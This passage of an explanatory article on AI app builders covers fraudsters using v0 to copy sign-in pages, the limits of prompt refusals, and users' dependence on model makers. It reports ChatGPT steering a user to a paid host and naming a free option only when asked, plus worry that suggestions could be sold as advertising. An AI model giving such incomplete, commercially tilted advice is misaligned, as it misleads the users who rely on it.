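People can also use these tools to build harmful applications. In July 2025 the login company Okta reported that criminals were using v0, an app builder, to copy companies' sign-in pages from short text prompts. A fake sign-in page only has to look right and save what people type, and it can succeed if it stays online for a few hours. Most of the weaknesses that make an application built from one sentence unfit for real customers, such as a lack of backups, updates and support, therefore don't matter to a fraudster.

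Toolmakers can refuse an obvious request to copy a bank's website. But a request for a blue login page with a logo at the top could come from a fraudster or a café, and the code would be the same. The company that hosts the page can check what it is called, where it sends passwords and who published it, which should work better than judging the prompt.

### Depending on the model's maker

People who build their own software don't depend on another company's decisions about the product. Techdirt's writer was glad that no product manager could spoil the task list in pursuit of growth. But anyone who can't read the code depends on a model to change it, and the model's maker sets the price and the limits. Lawson was surprised by how quickly he used up his allowance. He was sometimes tempted to skip the planning step to save some of it, and often had to wait for the limit to reset.

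Models also influence which other companies get business. Lawson chose a database and a hosting service that Claude had suggested, and he remarked that such suggestions would be an obvious place to sell advertising. ChatGPT directed Vlamis to a host that charged $7.25 a month and mentioned a free alternative only when she asked. She later moved the site to OpenAI's own hosting, which costs subscribers nothing extra but gives one company control of the model, the code and the running site. At launch, OpenAI didn't offer public publishing in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

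An owner can keep the option of leaving a provider. Lawson exported his project from Bolt when he wanted a different agent, and he chose an open-source database that he could run elsewhere. Cheap models with public weights have become good enough to take over many small applications if a provider raises its prices.

All the AI models, however, draw on the same open-source code. Malo and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Koren and others in which people who use open-source components through an AI stop reporting faults in them and stop rewarding the volunteers who maintain them. If those volunteers gave up, a café owner's application could depend on a payment component that nobody maintains, even after the owner had changed AI providers.
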